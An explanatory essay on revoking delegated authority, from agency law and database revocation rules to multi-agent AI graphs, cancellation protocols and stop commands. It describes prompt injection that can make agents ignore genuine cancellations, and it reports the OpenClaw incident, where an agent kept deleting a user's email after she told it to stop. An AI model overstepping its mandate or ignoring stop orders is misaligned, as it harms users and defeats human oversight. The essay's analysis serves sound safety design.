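In the furniture company, the buyer who signed for the oak on Friday had heard nothing, so he still had actual authority. The company must honour the contract and has no claim against him. If the manager had telephoned him on Thursday and he had signed anyway, he would have had no actual authority, but a sawmill that had been negotiating with him for weeks would have had no reason to suspect it. The company would still owe the sawmill, though it could try to recover the money from the buyer. To be safe, the director has to tell the sawmill as well as her own staff.

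Under the *Restatement*, a person has notice of a fact if he knows it, has reason to know it or has received an effective notification of it. He doesn't have to believe it, so a buyer can't keep his authority by leaving a letter unopened or deciding that it must be a joke. His authority can also end without any message, if he should realize from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If he reads that the company has sold its only factory, he should stop and ask. Bathurst's letter barred Pakenham from drawing that kind of inference, but a buyer who waits for an answer usually loses only a day.

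These rules place most of the loss on the principal. That gives her a reason to send the cancellation quickly, by a route that works, and to keep a list of everyone who might rely on the old authority. She is in the best position to do this, since at first only she knows that she has changed her mind. The agent could protect himself only by asking again before every step, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

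The law has not always favoured the agent. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), English solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane, which had ended their authority. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs, holding that they had implicitly promised that they had authority. That decision gives agents a reason to check on their principals. Under older American law, a principal's death ended the agent's authority at once, even if the agent had not heard of it. The *Restatement* now requires that the agent have notice in that case too.

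Compensation works best for contracts, where the loss is a sum of money and the parties can find each other. President Ferdinand Marcos pardoned Onoda for any crimes on Lubang, but when Onoda returned to the island in 1996, the town council of Looc asked him to compensate the families of seven people it believed he had killed.

### Why an AI agent may refuse a genuine cancellation

A language model cannot recognise a commander by face, because everything reaches it through its context window, almost all of it as text. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by planting instructions in a web page, email or document so that an agent will follow them as if they came from its user. Developers therefore teach models to treat such material as information and to take orders only from certain sources.

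The defence can also keep out a genuine cancellation. Suppose the furniture director has replaced her timber buyer with an AI agent that reads the buyer's old mailbox. She drops the tables and emails that address an order to stop buying oak. The agent opens the message with its email tool, just as it would open a forgery from a rival company that wanted the same timber. If the agent ignores orders in emails so that the rival can't stop its purchases, it will also ignore the director's order and sign the contract.

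The agent can resolve this by treating the email as evidence rather than as an order, and estimating how likely it is that the director has changed her mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior probability of this is 0.02, that such an email would arrive with probability 0.8 if she had changed her mind, and that a forgery would arrive with probability 0.01 if she hadn't. The probability that the project is off is then about 0.62. That is not enough to justify cancelling everything, but it is more than enough to justify asking the director before signing.

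If every suspicious email makes the agent pause, rivals will learn to send more of them. Once the chance of a forgery reaches 20 per cent, the same email implies only about an 8 per cent chance that the project has been cancelled, and an agent that still stops for each one will get little done. Asking the director helps only if she answers and the forger doesn't control the channel.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

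OpenAI addresses this problem in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer who built the application, the user, and finally guidelines that context can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up has delegated it to them. So "stop buying oak" is an instruction if the director types it into the conversation, but not if the agent finds it in an email.

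A later message replaces an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts the earlier one, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. It is hard to tell whether a vague message does this. If the director writes "let's look at chairs instead", she may have given up the tables or may only be curious about chairs. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, while allowing for cues such as the time between messages. That suits a conversation, where the worst result is usually an irrelevant answer, but an agent with a budget would lean towards carrying out the old mandate.

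Other rules have the opposite effect. If it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should lean towards asking the user before it does anything that could cause harm or loss. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company wiki page contains orders to turn off two-factor authentication, and the model should check with the user before following them. The same approach would suit an emailed cancellation. Every long assignment must also have a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope. A subagent must respect later changes to the assignment, including requests to stop.

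The ban on following instructions in tool results is not absolute. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for the same day allows a model to give relevant tool results some implicit authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An agent working through a list of purchase orders could reasonably treat an order marked "cancelled" as cancelled. An attacker who can edit the list could add that mark falsely, though this will often do less harm than adding a false instruction to pay.

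OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and updates the chain of command. The commentator thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI has moved the control of side effects from its fixed rules to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. The limits on an agent's assignment remain strict in an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A model booking a business trip has a budget of 4,000 dollars and 24 hours, and may not exceed either, even for the user's benefit.

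Clubic also describes a case where a later request shouldn't automatically override an earlier one. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking, because the old instruction wasn't meant to cover that. The user gave his first instruction to restrain his later self, so a model that treated every new request as a cancellation would make the instruction useless.

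OpenAI does not want a model to settle such doubts by pursuing its own idea of the greater good. *Our approach to the model spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It says the models should follow the chain of command, even when some people might disagree.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop an action. This holds even when Claude is confident in its reasoning and stopping seems to conflict with its other values. Anthropic argues that training is imperfect, so a model may have bad values or mistaken beliefs without being able to tell. It adds that this does not mean blind obedience or doing whatever any user wants. Claude, like Onoda, must therefore decide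 whether an order to stop really comes from someone entitled to give it.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Experiments are needed to show how models behave when a goal changes.

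The director can avoid much of the difficulty by cancelling through the channel she used to give the order. She can also specify in the original mandate what a valid cancellation will look like, as Bathurst did. For software, that could be a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. An email with a valid signature would be as good as a message typed into the conversation, provided the agent's instructions tell it to accept one. But the signature proves only that someone used the key, and a thief could use it as easily as the rebels in Tokyo used General Mori's seal.

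## Finding every mandate that depended on the cancelled one

Even if the furniture company's manager reads and believes a signed cancellation, it stops only him. To reach the timber buyer he forgot, he needs a record of everyone he gave part of the job to, and each of them needs a record of anyone they passed work on to. He also needs a rule for subordinates with more than one superior. If the buyer was also ordering oak for another manager, the company will probably want that order to go through.

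Database engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they began to let users share data without going through a central administrator. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a solution for System R, a database then under development at IBM. The paper's rule is for revoking access rights, but a manager has to make the same search to find all the work he has handed out.

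### The System R rule

In System R, the user who creates a table of data has every right over it. She can grant another user a right, such as reading the table or adding rows, and can also let him pass that right on. These grants form a graph in which each user is a point and each grant is an arrow from giver to receiver. The system records the time of each grant.

After a revocation, the records must look as they would if the user had never made the grant. Some later grants would then have failed, because the people who made them would have had nothing to give. Griffiths and Wade find those grants in three steps:

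1. Delete the revoked grant.
2. Look at the grants of the same right that the receiver still holds and may pass on, and find the earliest. If there are none, take the present time.
3. Revoke every grant of that right that the receiver made before that time, and repeat all three steps for each one.

Computer scientists call this cascading revocation, because revoking one grant can cause the grants that depended on it to be revoked too. A grant survives only if the person who made it owns the database table or holds an earlier grant that also survives.

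In an invented example, A owns a table of timber orders. At time 10, A grants B the right to add orders to it, and at time 15 A grants C the same right. B grants it to D at 20, D grants it to E at 22, and C grants it to D at 25. Every grant includes permission to pass the right on. Then A revokes B's right.

B has no other source for the right, so B's grant to D is cancelled too. D keeps the right because C also granted it. But D granted it to E at time 22, before C had granted it to D. If A had never granted B the right, D would have had no right to pass on at that time, so E loses it.

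Under a simpler rule, a user keeps a right as long as a path of grants still leads from the owner to her. A path from A through C and D still reaches E, so E would keep the right.

| Grant | Time | System R's rule | Rule that counts only paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | revoked | revoked |
| A to C | 15 | stands | stands |
| B to D | 20 | revoked | revoked |
| D to E | 22 | revoked | stands |
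| C to D | 25 | stands | stands |

Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, work through a graph of almost the same shape and get the same result for D and E. In their version, D also grants the right to a sixth user, F, after receiving it from C, and F keeps it.

Dates also stop users from keeping a revoked right by granting it to each other. Suppose A grants a right to X, who passes it to Y. Y passes it back to X at time 15, and X then passes it to Z. If A revokes X's right, a rule that checks only whether X still has a grant would leave everything in place, because X has one from Y. System R's rule first revokes X's grant to Y, because it is older than 15. It then revokes Y's grant back to X, and finally X's grant to Z. The path rule also gives the right answer here, since no path from A leads into the loop any more, but a computer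 has to trace the graph back to the owner to check this. With dates, it only has to compare the grants of one user at a time.

Griffiths and Wade mishandled repeated grants. If the same person granted the same right to the same user twice, System R kept only the earlier date. Ronald Fagin's *On an Authorization Mechanism* (1978) showed that the system could then deny people rights they ought to have. In the example above, suppose D grants the right to E again at time 30. System R ignores the repeat, so E still loses the right when A revokes B, although D could have made the second grant on C's authority alone. Fagin's version stores both grants, and he proved it correct. A manager who confirms an old order should likewise record the confirmation as a new order, because it may rest on a different authority from the first.

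### Dates or paths

The best argument for System R's rule is that nobody with surviving authority has approved E's position. C gave D the right at 25, perhaps for a new piece of work, and may never have heard of E. If E is working on something that A has just dropped, C's later grant is no reason to let that work continue. If D still needs E, D can quickly grant the right again, and will have to think about whether the work is still wanted.

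That moment can be disruptive when hundreds of people depend on D, because they all have to wait for someone to reissue their rights. Bertino and colleagues add that revoking a right also disables the programs that rely on it. The dates can also matter for no good reason. If C had granted the right to D at 21 instead of 25, E would have kept it, though E's work would have been the same.

The path rule avoids that arbitrariness. D has full authority today and could reappoint E immediately, so cutting E off may only cause an interruption. The rule also works without a common clock, which is useful when the people in the chain belong to different companies. It suits standing permissions, such as a key to the warehouse, where the reason for the original grant hardly matters. For a task with a particular purpose, System R's rule is safer because E must stop until someone with valid authority decides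 the task should continue.

### Two opposite errors

A search for dependent mandates can stop too much. If the manager cancels everything his buyer is doing, he also stops the purchase of oak for flooring, which another manager's order still authorizes.

The opposite error is to let cancelled work continue under authority given for other work. The buyer loses his authority to buy oak for the tables but may still buy it for the floors. If the company's records show only that he may buy oak, he can complete the table order using the authority the flooring manager gave him. System R's dates don't prevent this if the flooring manager gave him that authority first.

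Griffiths and Wade recognised the danger and proposed labels. Suppose A and B each grant X the same right, and A's grant carries a label. X passes the right to Y under A's label. When A revokes the grant, Y loses the right, even though X still has it from B. Without the label, Y might keep the right because of B's grant, which A knew nothing about. In the furniture company, the label could be the name of the project. Cancelling the tables would then end every order marked "tables" without affecting the orders for the floors. This works only if the buyers mark their orders correctly.

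### Eight kinds of revocation

In 2001 Åsa Hagström and three colleagues classified revocations into eight kinds, based on three choices with two options each. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019) set out the steps of each kind in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*.

The choice they call propagation is whether a revocation also affects the people further down. A global revocation removes the rights that depended on the person who has lost his, while a local one affects only him. Cramer and colleagues suggest a local revocation for an employee who moves to another post and a global one for an employee who has abused his rights.

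Bertino and colleagues had already designed a local revocation for databases, in which the person who revokes a right takes over the grants that its holder made with it. In the worked example, A would take over B's grant to D with its original date of 20, so D's grant to E at 22 would also stand. A would then be responsible for grants she had never made, and Bertino and colleagues suggest telling her about them or keeping a log of who originally made them.

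For the furniture company, the choice depends on why the manager is losing his mandate. If he has been promoted and the tables are still going ahead, a local revocation lets the buyers keep working under the director. If the director has cancelled the tables, a local revocation would leave every buyer with a stale mandate, now in her name. Software that has only one "remove manager" command for both cases will handle one of them incorrectly.

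The second choice, dominance, determines whether a revocation also removes rights granted by other superiors. A weak revocation leaves those rights in place, while a strong one removes them if the other superiors' own authority depends on the person doing the revoking. In the worked example, C's authority comes from A, so a strong global revocation of B would also remove C's grant to D, and both D and E would lose the right. This stops the cancelled mandate from continuing under C's grant, but it also cancels work that C may have had good reason to order.

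Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, object that the result of a strong global revocation can depend on who acts first. In their example, A has granted a right to both B and C. A is about to revoke B's right, and B is about to grant the right to C as well. C keeps the right if A acts first, but if B does, C loses even the right that came directly from A. Nobody intends that result or could predict it in a busy system.

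The last choice, resilience, is whether to delete a grant or block it. After a deletion, another superior who doesn't know about it can grant the same right again. A block, which Hagström and colleagues call a negative authorisation, stays on record and can override later grants if the system ranks prohibitions above permissions. For a cancelled project, such a block would stop a colleague from assigning the work again.

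Blocks are also easier to reverse. Cramer and Casini describe a user, C, who deletes a grant that A made to B and then turns out to be untrustworthy. A takes away C's power to revoke, but B's right stays deleted until someone grants it again. If C had blocked the grant instead of deleting it, the block could have lapsed along with C's power. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. An alert about one agent would restrict what others in the same branch may do, although their credentials would remain valid. The paper presents only a design, with worked examples but no experiments.

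### AI agents with several superiors

Software that coordinates AI agents often lets several orchestrators share one specialist, such as a subagent that checks invoices. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define who should lose authority when one superior withdraws. Let G be the graph of delegations, e the withdrawn link, and reach(G) the set of agents that someone can reach by following the arrows from a trusted starting point. The agents who should lose authority are

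T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where the backslash means "except those in". Liu and colleagues prove that these are exactly the agents for whom every path from a starting point runs through e. This is the path rule, so in the worked example only B loses authority and E carries on. It applies where one valid superior is enough. A payment that needs two signatures would require a different definition.

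Let T be the set of agents who should lose authority. Over-revocation is the number of agents outside T that a method cuts off, and under-revocation is the number inside T that it misses. Suppose A and B both direct C, who directs D. If only A withdraws, nobody should lose authority, but a method that cuts off everyone below the withdrawn link would stop both C and D. That method is exact only if nobody in the graph has a second superior. Another common method follows links only through one company's records. If A was C's only superior and D belongs to a different company, this method stops C but misses D.

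A third trap appears when A and B both withdraw from C. Either withdrawal alone would leave C with a superior, so a program that checks each one against the original graph will find nobody to stop. Together, the withdrawals cut C off. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 batches of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs, and combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of them. This can happen when a principal cancels a project through all her managers at once, so the program must remove all the links before it looks for agents who have been cut off.

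Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, to see how often agents share a subordinate. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several superiors. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn link gave the right answer in 35.7 per cent of cases, and stopping at the company's own records in 49 per cent. In 320 withdrawals, an agent still had another superior. Their rule preserved that agent every time, while cutting off everything below the link never did.

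That last result follows from the definition, since the rule itself defines the right answer. The percentages are more informative, but they describe workflows that Liu and colleagues chose, and the repeats add almost no information because they were deterministic. Public code gives some independent support, since 31 of 47 graphs extracted from 28 other developers' LangGraph applications had a step with several predecessors. However, nobody observed those applications running or an agent's authority being revoked in them.

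VERA also includes a working prototype, in which companies sign their delegations so that others can check who has lost authority. Each agent's operator signs a complete list of the superiors it has accepted, so a dishonest company can't make an agent look abandoned by hiding a superior. Checking the evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took less than half a second. Liu and colleagues prove that the check gives the exact answer for the revocations the checker has received, if operators sign honestly. They leave open how to get the revocations to the checker.

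### Why current access is not enough

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that a principal who records only who has authority and who can reach whom through the chain will lack information she needs when she cancels a mandate.

The simplest example has an organisation and two agents. In one version, the organisation authorises Agent 1, who authorises Agent 2 to export some data. In the other, the organisation has also authorised Agent 2 directly. If the organisation revokes Agent 1's authority, Agent 2 must stop in the first version but may continue in the second. A table of who can reach whom doesn't show this difference, because it is identical in both versions.

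The number of hidden differences grows very quickly. Take a chain that runs from the owner through N agents, one after another. Besides the links of the chain, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts that skip forward over at least one agent. Adding a shortcut never changes who can reach whom, because the chain already connects them. But each shortcut can become decisive later, if someone revokes all the other forward links into the same agent. Each may be present or absent, so the same table of who can reach whom is compatible with at least

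2^(N(N − 1)/2)

situations that call for different decisions in future. For ten agents that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. The record doesn't have to be enormous, since 45 yes-or-no entries are enough to tell these cases apart, but it does have to include the individual grants.

If mandates could not be revoked, the record would only have to list who is currently authorised. Allowing each agent only one superior also shrinks the record, but then no agent can have a backup superior. System R must also record the date of each grant, because moving C's grant from 25 to 21 in the worked example changes what happens to E.

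Choi and colleagues' proofs cover two ways of treating the grants of someone who has lost authority. A cascading system deletes them. What they call a persistent-edge system keeps them on file without effect, and they can become active again if the person regains authority. This is convenient after a mistaken revocation. But if the director drops the tables and later gives the same manager a new project, his renewed authority could reactivate his old grants to the buyers, including a mandate that everyone thought had ended.

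They also tested whether language models can make these decisions, using pairs of invented cases. Both cases in a pair had the same current permissions and the same revocation but opposite correct answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history, but none with an automatic extract of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The two extracts in each pair were identical, so better reasoning would not have helped.

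Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, had to keep their own notes as grants and revocations arrived in batches. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs using its notes and 94 using an exact ledger, while Gemma solved 61 and 88. The ledger always fitted within the limit on the notes, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference. In the cases with cascades, Gemma's notes often kept a grant but lost the earlier grant it depended on, and that link is needed to find stale mandates. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because they described the ledger as complete but warned that the notes might have gaps.

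All the cases were synthetic, and neither ResidualAuth nor VERA measures a deployed system. Still, one of Choi and colleagues' tests supports keeping the ledger outside the model and checking each action against it. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two separate sets of 128 cases. All eight went through when the check was only advisory, and none did when it could block actions. But the check can catch an action only before it starts, and a job may already be running when it loses its authority.

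## Stopping work that is already under way

Suppose the furniture company's manager remembers the timber buyer after all and calls him on Friday morning. The buyer believes him and is willing to stop, but he signed the contract an hour ago.

A buyer can drop a deal with a sawmill on his own until he signs the contract, but after that he needs the sawmill's consent. The signature is the commit point, the moment after which someone can no longer withdraw an action alone. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) applies the same idea to software. An email passes its commit point when the program hands it over for delivery, and a payment does so when the program sends the request that takes the money.

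The commit point often comes long before any visible result. The oak may not arrive for three weeks, but the sawmill needs no further decision from the buyer to deliver it, so a director who sees an empty yard on Friday afternoon can't conclude that no timber is coming. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, therefore place the commit point at the last check of authority and count whatever follows as part of the same action.

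### Rotterdam and Cuba

On 14 May 1940, during the German invasion of the Netherlands, General Rudolf Schmidt was negotiating the surrender of Rotterdam while German bombers were preparing to attack it. The Dutch commander, Colonel Pieter Scharroo, had sent back Schmidt's first ultimatum because it lacked a name, rank and signature. Schmidt sent word to postpone the air attack and wrote a second ultimatum with a later deadline.

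His message didn't reach the crews in time. They had wound in their long trailing aerials near the target, so headquarters could no longer reach them by radio. As a last means of recall, the Germans had arranged to fire red flares from the ground. About 90 Heinkel bombers approached in two groups. The leader of the southern group saw the flares after his first three aircraft had dropped their bombs, and he turned the other 33 away. The other group's 54 aircraft bombed the city, and the usual explanation is that their crews missed the flares in the smoke and haze. Some 850 people died and about 80,000 lost their homes.

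Each aircraft reached its own commit point when it dropped its bombs, so the same signal came too late for three crews but in time for the 33 behind them. The crews had also become harder to reach as they flew. An officer could have stopped them with a telephone call while they were at the airfield, but over Rotterdam they had to notice a flare through the smoke. Historians still argue about whether senior air force commanders wanted the raid to go ahead regardless of what Schmidt had written. If they did, the order to bomb still had their backing, and the missed flares only partly explain why the raid went ahead.

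During the missile crisis of October 1962, the CIA sent sabotage teams to Cuba as part of Operation Mongoose, its campaign against Fidel Castro's government. Nikita Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the Soviet missiles, and Washington called off sabotage operations two days later. But some teams had already left and were out of reach for days. According to Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, one of them blew up a Cuban industrial plant on 8 November.

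The halt kept further teams at home but did not stop the men already on the island with explosives and a target. The timing was dangerous because American and Soviet negotiators were still arguing about the removal of Soviet bombers from Cuba. The Cuban and Soviet governments could see the explosion but not the halt order, so they could reasonably have taken the explosion for a deliberate breach of faith. A principal with a stale mandate abroad may therefore have to warn the other side as well as recall its own people.

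### A cancelled AI task, step by step

Software can leave work behind in more ways than an army can. Suppose that the furniture director has given the manager's job to an orchestrator. On Monday it starts to prepare for the oak tables:

1. It gives a subagent the job of negotiating with sawmills.
2. It puts an order for varnish into a queue, a list of messages that another program works through in its own time.
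3. It sets up a scheduled job that checks the price of oak every morning and buys a load if the price falls below a limit.
4. It reserves six lorries with a haulage firm, whose computer will turn the reservation into a firm booking on Thursday unless somebody withdraws it.

On Tuesday the director presses the stop button. The orchestrator's program ends, and her screen shows the task as cancelled.

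The subagent runs as a separate program, perhaps on another company's computers, and goes on negotiating under the instructions it already has. The program that empties the queue isn't connected to the stop button, so it sends the varnish order when that order's turn comes. The scheduled job is harder to find because it isn't running on Tuesday afternoon, and a technician who lists the active programs won't see it until the next morning. For the lorries, the haulage firm's computer will reach the commit point on Thursday without any further action by the furniture company.

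The orchestrator could have withdrawn each of these before it stopped, but a withdrawal can also fail. Suppose it reserves the lorries and releases them a second later, but the release arrives first. The haulage firm's computer finds nothing to release, discards the message and then accepts the reservation. To prevent this, the computer would have to record the release and refuse the reservation when it arrived.

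### Orphans

Programmers met this problem when they began to spread one program over several computers. In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine sends another machine a request to run some code and waits for the answer. If the first machine crashes while waiting, the second keeps working for a caller that no longer exists. This leftover computation is called an orphan, and Bruce Nelson discussed how to deal with orphans in his 1981 doctoral thesis, *Remote Procedure Call*.

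The most direct remedy, extermination, requires the caller to log each call on disk before making it. When the caller restarts after a crash, it reads the log and kills any calls still running on its behalf, which are known as orphans. But an orphan may have made calls of its own to a third machine, and these grandchildren don't appear in the caller's log. The caller also can't reach orphans while the network is down. Other remedies give each call a time limit or have machines discard work that began before the caller's restart.

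Killing an orphan can also do damage. If it has locked a file to change it, the lock may stay in place and block all other access to the file. Any job it has already queued will still run.

Later programmers tried to prevent orphans. Under structured concurrency, a task may not end while any task that it started is still running. Nathaniel J. Smith argued for this rule in a 2018 essay, *Notes on structured concurrency*, and built it into Trio, a Python library. In Trio, a program opens a block called a nursery and starts its child tasks there. It can't leave the block until all of them have finished, and if it cancels the block, the cancellation goes to every child.

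Under this rule, an orchestrator could not report that it had stopped while its subagent was still negotiating. But the rule doesn't make the subagent stop any faster. A child task checks for cancellation only at certain points in its code, and the parent has to wait until it reaches one. The rule also normally covers only tasks inside one running program. A scheduled job or a reservation with a haulage firm isn't a child task, so the parent can follow the rule and end while both are still active.

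### What the agent protocols promise

Cancelling work between companies depends on which messages the two sides' software is built to exchange. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, lets agents from different makers give each other tasks.

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) advises a program to cancel a request that has timed out and stop waiting for the answer. Over a web connection, the program cancels the request by closing the stream that would have carried the answer. With a tool on the same computer, it sends a notice with the request's number. Neither method confirms to the sender that the work has stopped. The program may restart its timer whenever the tool reports progress, but it should still enforce a maximum wait, because a runaway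 job could otherwise keep extending its deadline forever.

Cancellation is optional under the draft rules on the Model Context Protocol website. For longer jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) introduced an experimental mechanism called a task, a lasting record of a job's state that the client can check later. A later Model Context Protocol proposal moves tasks out of the core rules into an extension, where developers can change them more quickly. Zhu and Wang describe task cancellation as "eventually consistent", which means that the recorded state may take a while to catch up.

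The A2A rules are similarly limited. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the relevant command as cancelling a task in progress. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for an earlier version, adds that if the agent supports cancellation, the caller should expect no more updates. An agent that sends no more updates may still be buying timber. The caller can't easily check, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without showing each other their plans or tools. Zhu and Wang read A2A as requiring an agent to try to cancel, without guaranteeing that all the work behind the task has stopped.

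This caution is sensible, since no protocol can recall an email that has already been sent. But a protocol can require the other side to report that it hasn't stopped. The defence company Anduril does this in the software that sends tasks to its agents, as described in *CancelTask*. If a task has not yet been sent to an agent, the software cancels it immediately. Once a task has been sent, the agent decides whether it can still be cancelled. If it can't, the agent must mark the request as rejected and explain why, so the operator knows that the work is continuing.

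### Proving that nothing more will happen

A careful director might look for three signs before she believes that the tables have been cancelled: the orchestrator has confirmed the cancellation, its access token (the digital pass it shows when requesting something) no longer works, and its program has exited. Zhu and Wang show that all three can be true while an action is still on its way.

In one counterexample, a worker on another company's computer serves two principals, A and B. While working for A, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a supplier. A's controller then cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end. But the queue had accepted the message before the cancellation, so the worker still picks it up and turns the reservation into a purchase, which requires neither the token nor the agent's process.

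Shutting down the worker would also end its valid work for B. But if it keeps running, it may use B's authority to finish A's purchase, just as the timber buyer could use the flooring order to buy oak for the tables. The graph of grants shows who may continue, but not what they have already started.

Asking each company whether it has finished isn't enough either. Suppose company P reports that it has no outgoing messages, just before it sends one to company Q. Q reports that it has no incoming messages, just before that one arrives. Both reports were true when the companies made them, but neither included the message.

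In Zhu and Wang's solution, a central record first retires the old mandate, using an epoch number to prevent anyone from issuing new work under it. Then every place where an action could become final sets up a fence, a check that refuses anything under the retired mandate. Actions that got through before the fence was in place receive a receipt. Each message that was in transit must have a matching record showing that it was accepted, refused or allowed to expire. Work that also has another principal's authority may continue only after an explicit switch to that authority.

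The result is one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the retired mandate can produce no further action at any of the registered places, and that everything it produced earlier is on record. "Not quiescent" means that someone has found live work, such as an open task or an unaccounted-for message. "Indeterminate" means that the evidence is missing or contradictory. If a supplier's system offers no way to check or block what it is doing, the verdict must be indeterminate, because a supplier that has stopped and one that hasn't would look the same from outside. The verdict stays indeterminate even if nothing happens during a longer wait.

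A separate "indeterminate" verdict helps the director a good deal, because a screen that offers only "running" and "cancelled" will show "cancelled" in the counterexample. But many suppliers reveal little about their systems, so software that shows "indeterminate" whenever it can't determine the status might do so often enough for people to start ignoring it.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In the most informative cases, a separate process scheduled an action, confirmed that it had received the cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway. With a cancellation alone, the action went through in both runs. It also went through in the one run where the mandate had been retired in the central record but there was no fence. In the two runs with a fence, the system refused the action. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had opened the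 records before the cancellation.

All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 falsified records they gave it. These tests check whether the design works as intended, but the actions were harmless entries in a local file and no outside service took part, so the results don't measure how often real cancellations fail. Zhu and Wang also didn't test revoking a token or ending a process alone; they argue from definitions that those steps are insufficient. Their proof assumes a complete list of the ways the old mandate could lead to an action. If nobody registered the scheduled job that buys oak, the system could declare the mandate quiescent on Tuesday and the job could still buy a load on Wednesday.

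*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports a related experiment on real machines. Eight gateways, programs that decide whether an agent's request may proceed, received their instructions through two relays. Both relays confirmed and stored a revocation, but the experimenters had cut the link between one relay and its four gateways. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 requests went through and changed files or databases, while none did when the link was intact. The proportion reflects only how many requests the experimenters had assigned to the four disconnected gateways. In a further test, an AI agent that chose its own next steps made 145 changes after the revocation when the link was cut, and none with normal delivery.

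Khan found a similar gap in software for building agents, where effects could land after a framework had reported a cancellation.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said her OpenClaw agent had started to clear out her inbox. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and one of her screenshots on his blog.

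Yue had asked the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. On the real one, the agent began running commands to delete mail. The screenshot shows her asking at 6.00 p.m. what was going on. At 6.01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6.02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6.03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, and one of its commands included a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended it there.

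According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction to wait. That is plausible, but nobody has published a log that would confirm it. In *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch says it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds. The agent later apologised and described what it had done, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, but a language model can write a convincing account of its own mistake without any access to the cause.

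If Yue is right about the summary, the agent made the first deletions because it had lost a limit on its original mandate. She had never authorised them, so they did not come from a stale mandate. The mandate became stale at 6.01, when she told the agent to stop and it went on.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages that had only just arrived. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" would have worked, because OpenClaw's code treats that word as a command. Her messages were longer. The release notes for a test version numbered for 24 February support this explanation, listing "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the phrases that would now stop the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). When Yue sent her messages, the software probably still treated such phrases as ordinary conversation and passed them to the model to read when it was ready.

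A message telling an agent to stop could take some time to reach it. In May, OpenClaw's *Command queue* described a default setting under which a message sent during a run reaches the model only after the current tool calls have finished. Other settings hold the message until the run ends, and an older one aborts the run at once. The software may have worked differently in February, but any agent that reads its messages between steps has the same kind of delay, which grows as the steps get longer.

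Suppose an agent reads messages only between steps, and one step is a loop that deletes five emails a second for 200 seconds. A stop message that arrives at a random moment during the loop will wait 100 seconds on average, while the agent deletes 500 more emails. If each step lasts only ten seconds, the average falls to 25 emails. A stop command that directly ends the program avoids the wait because the model doesn't have to read it.

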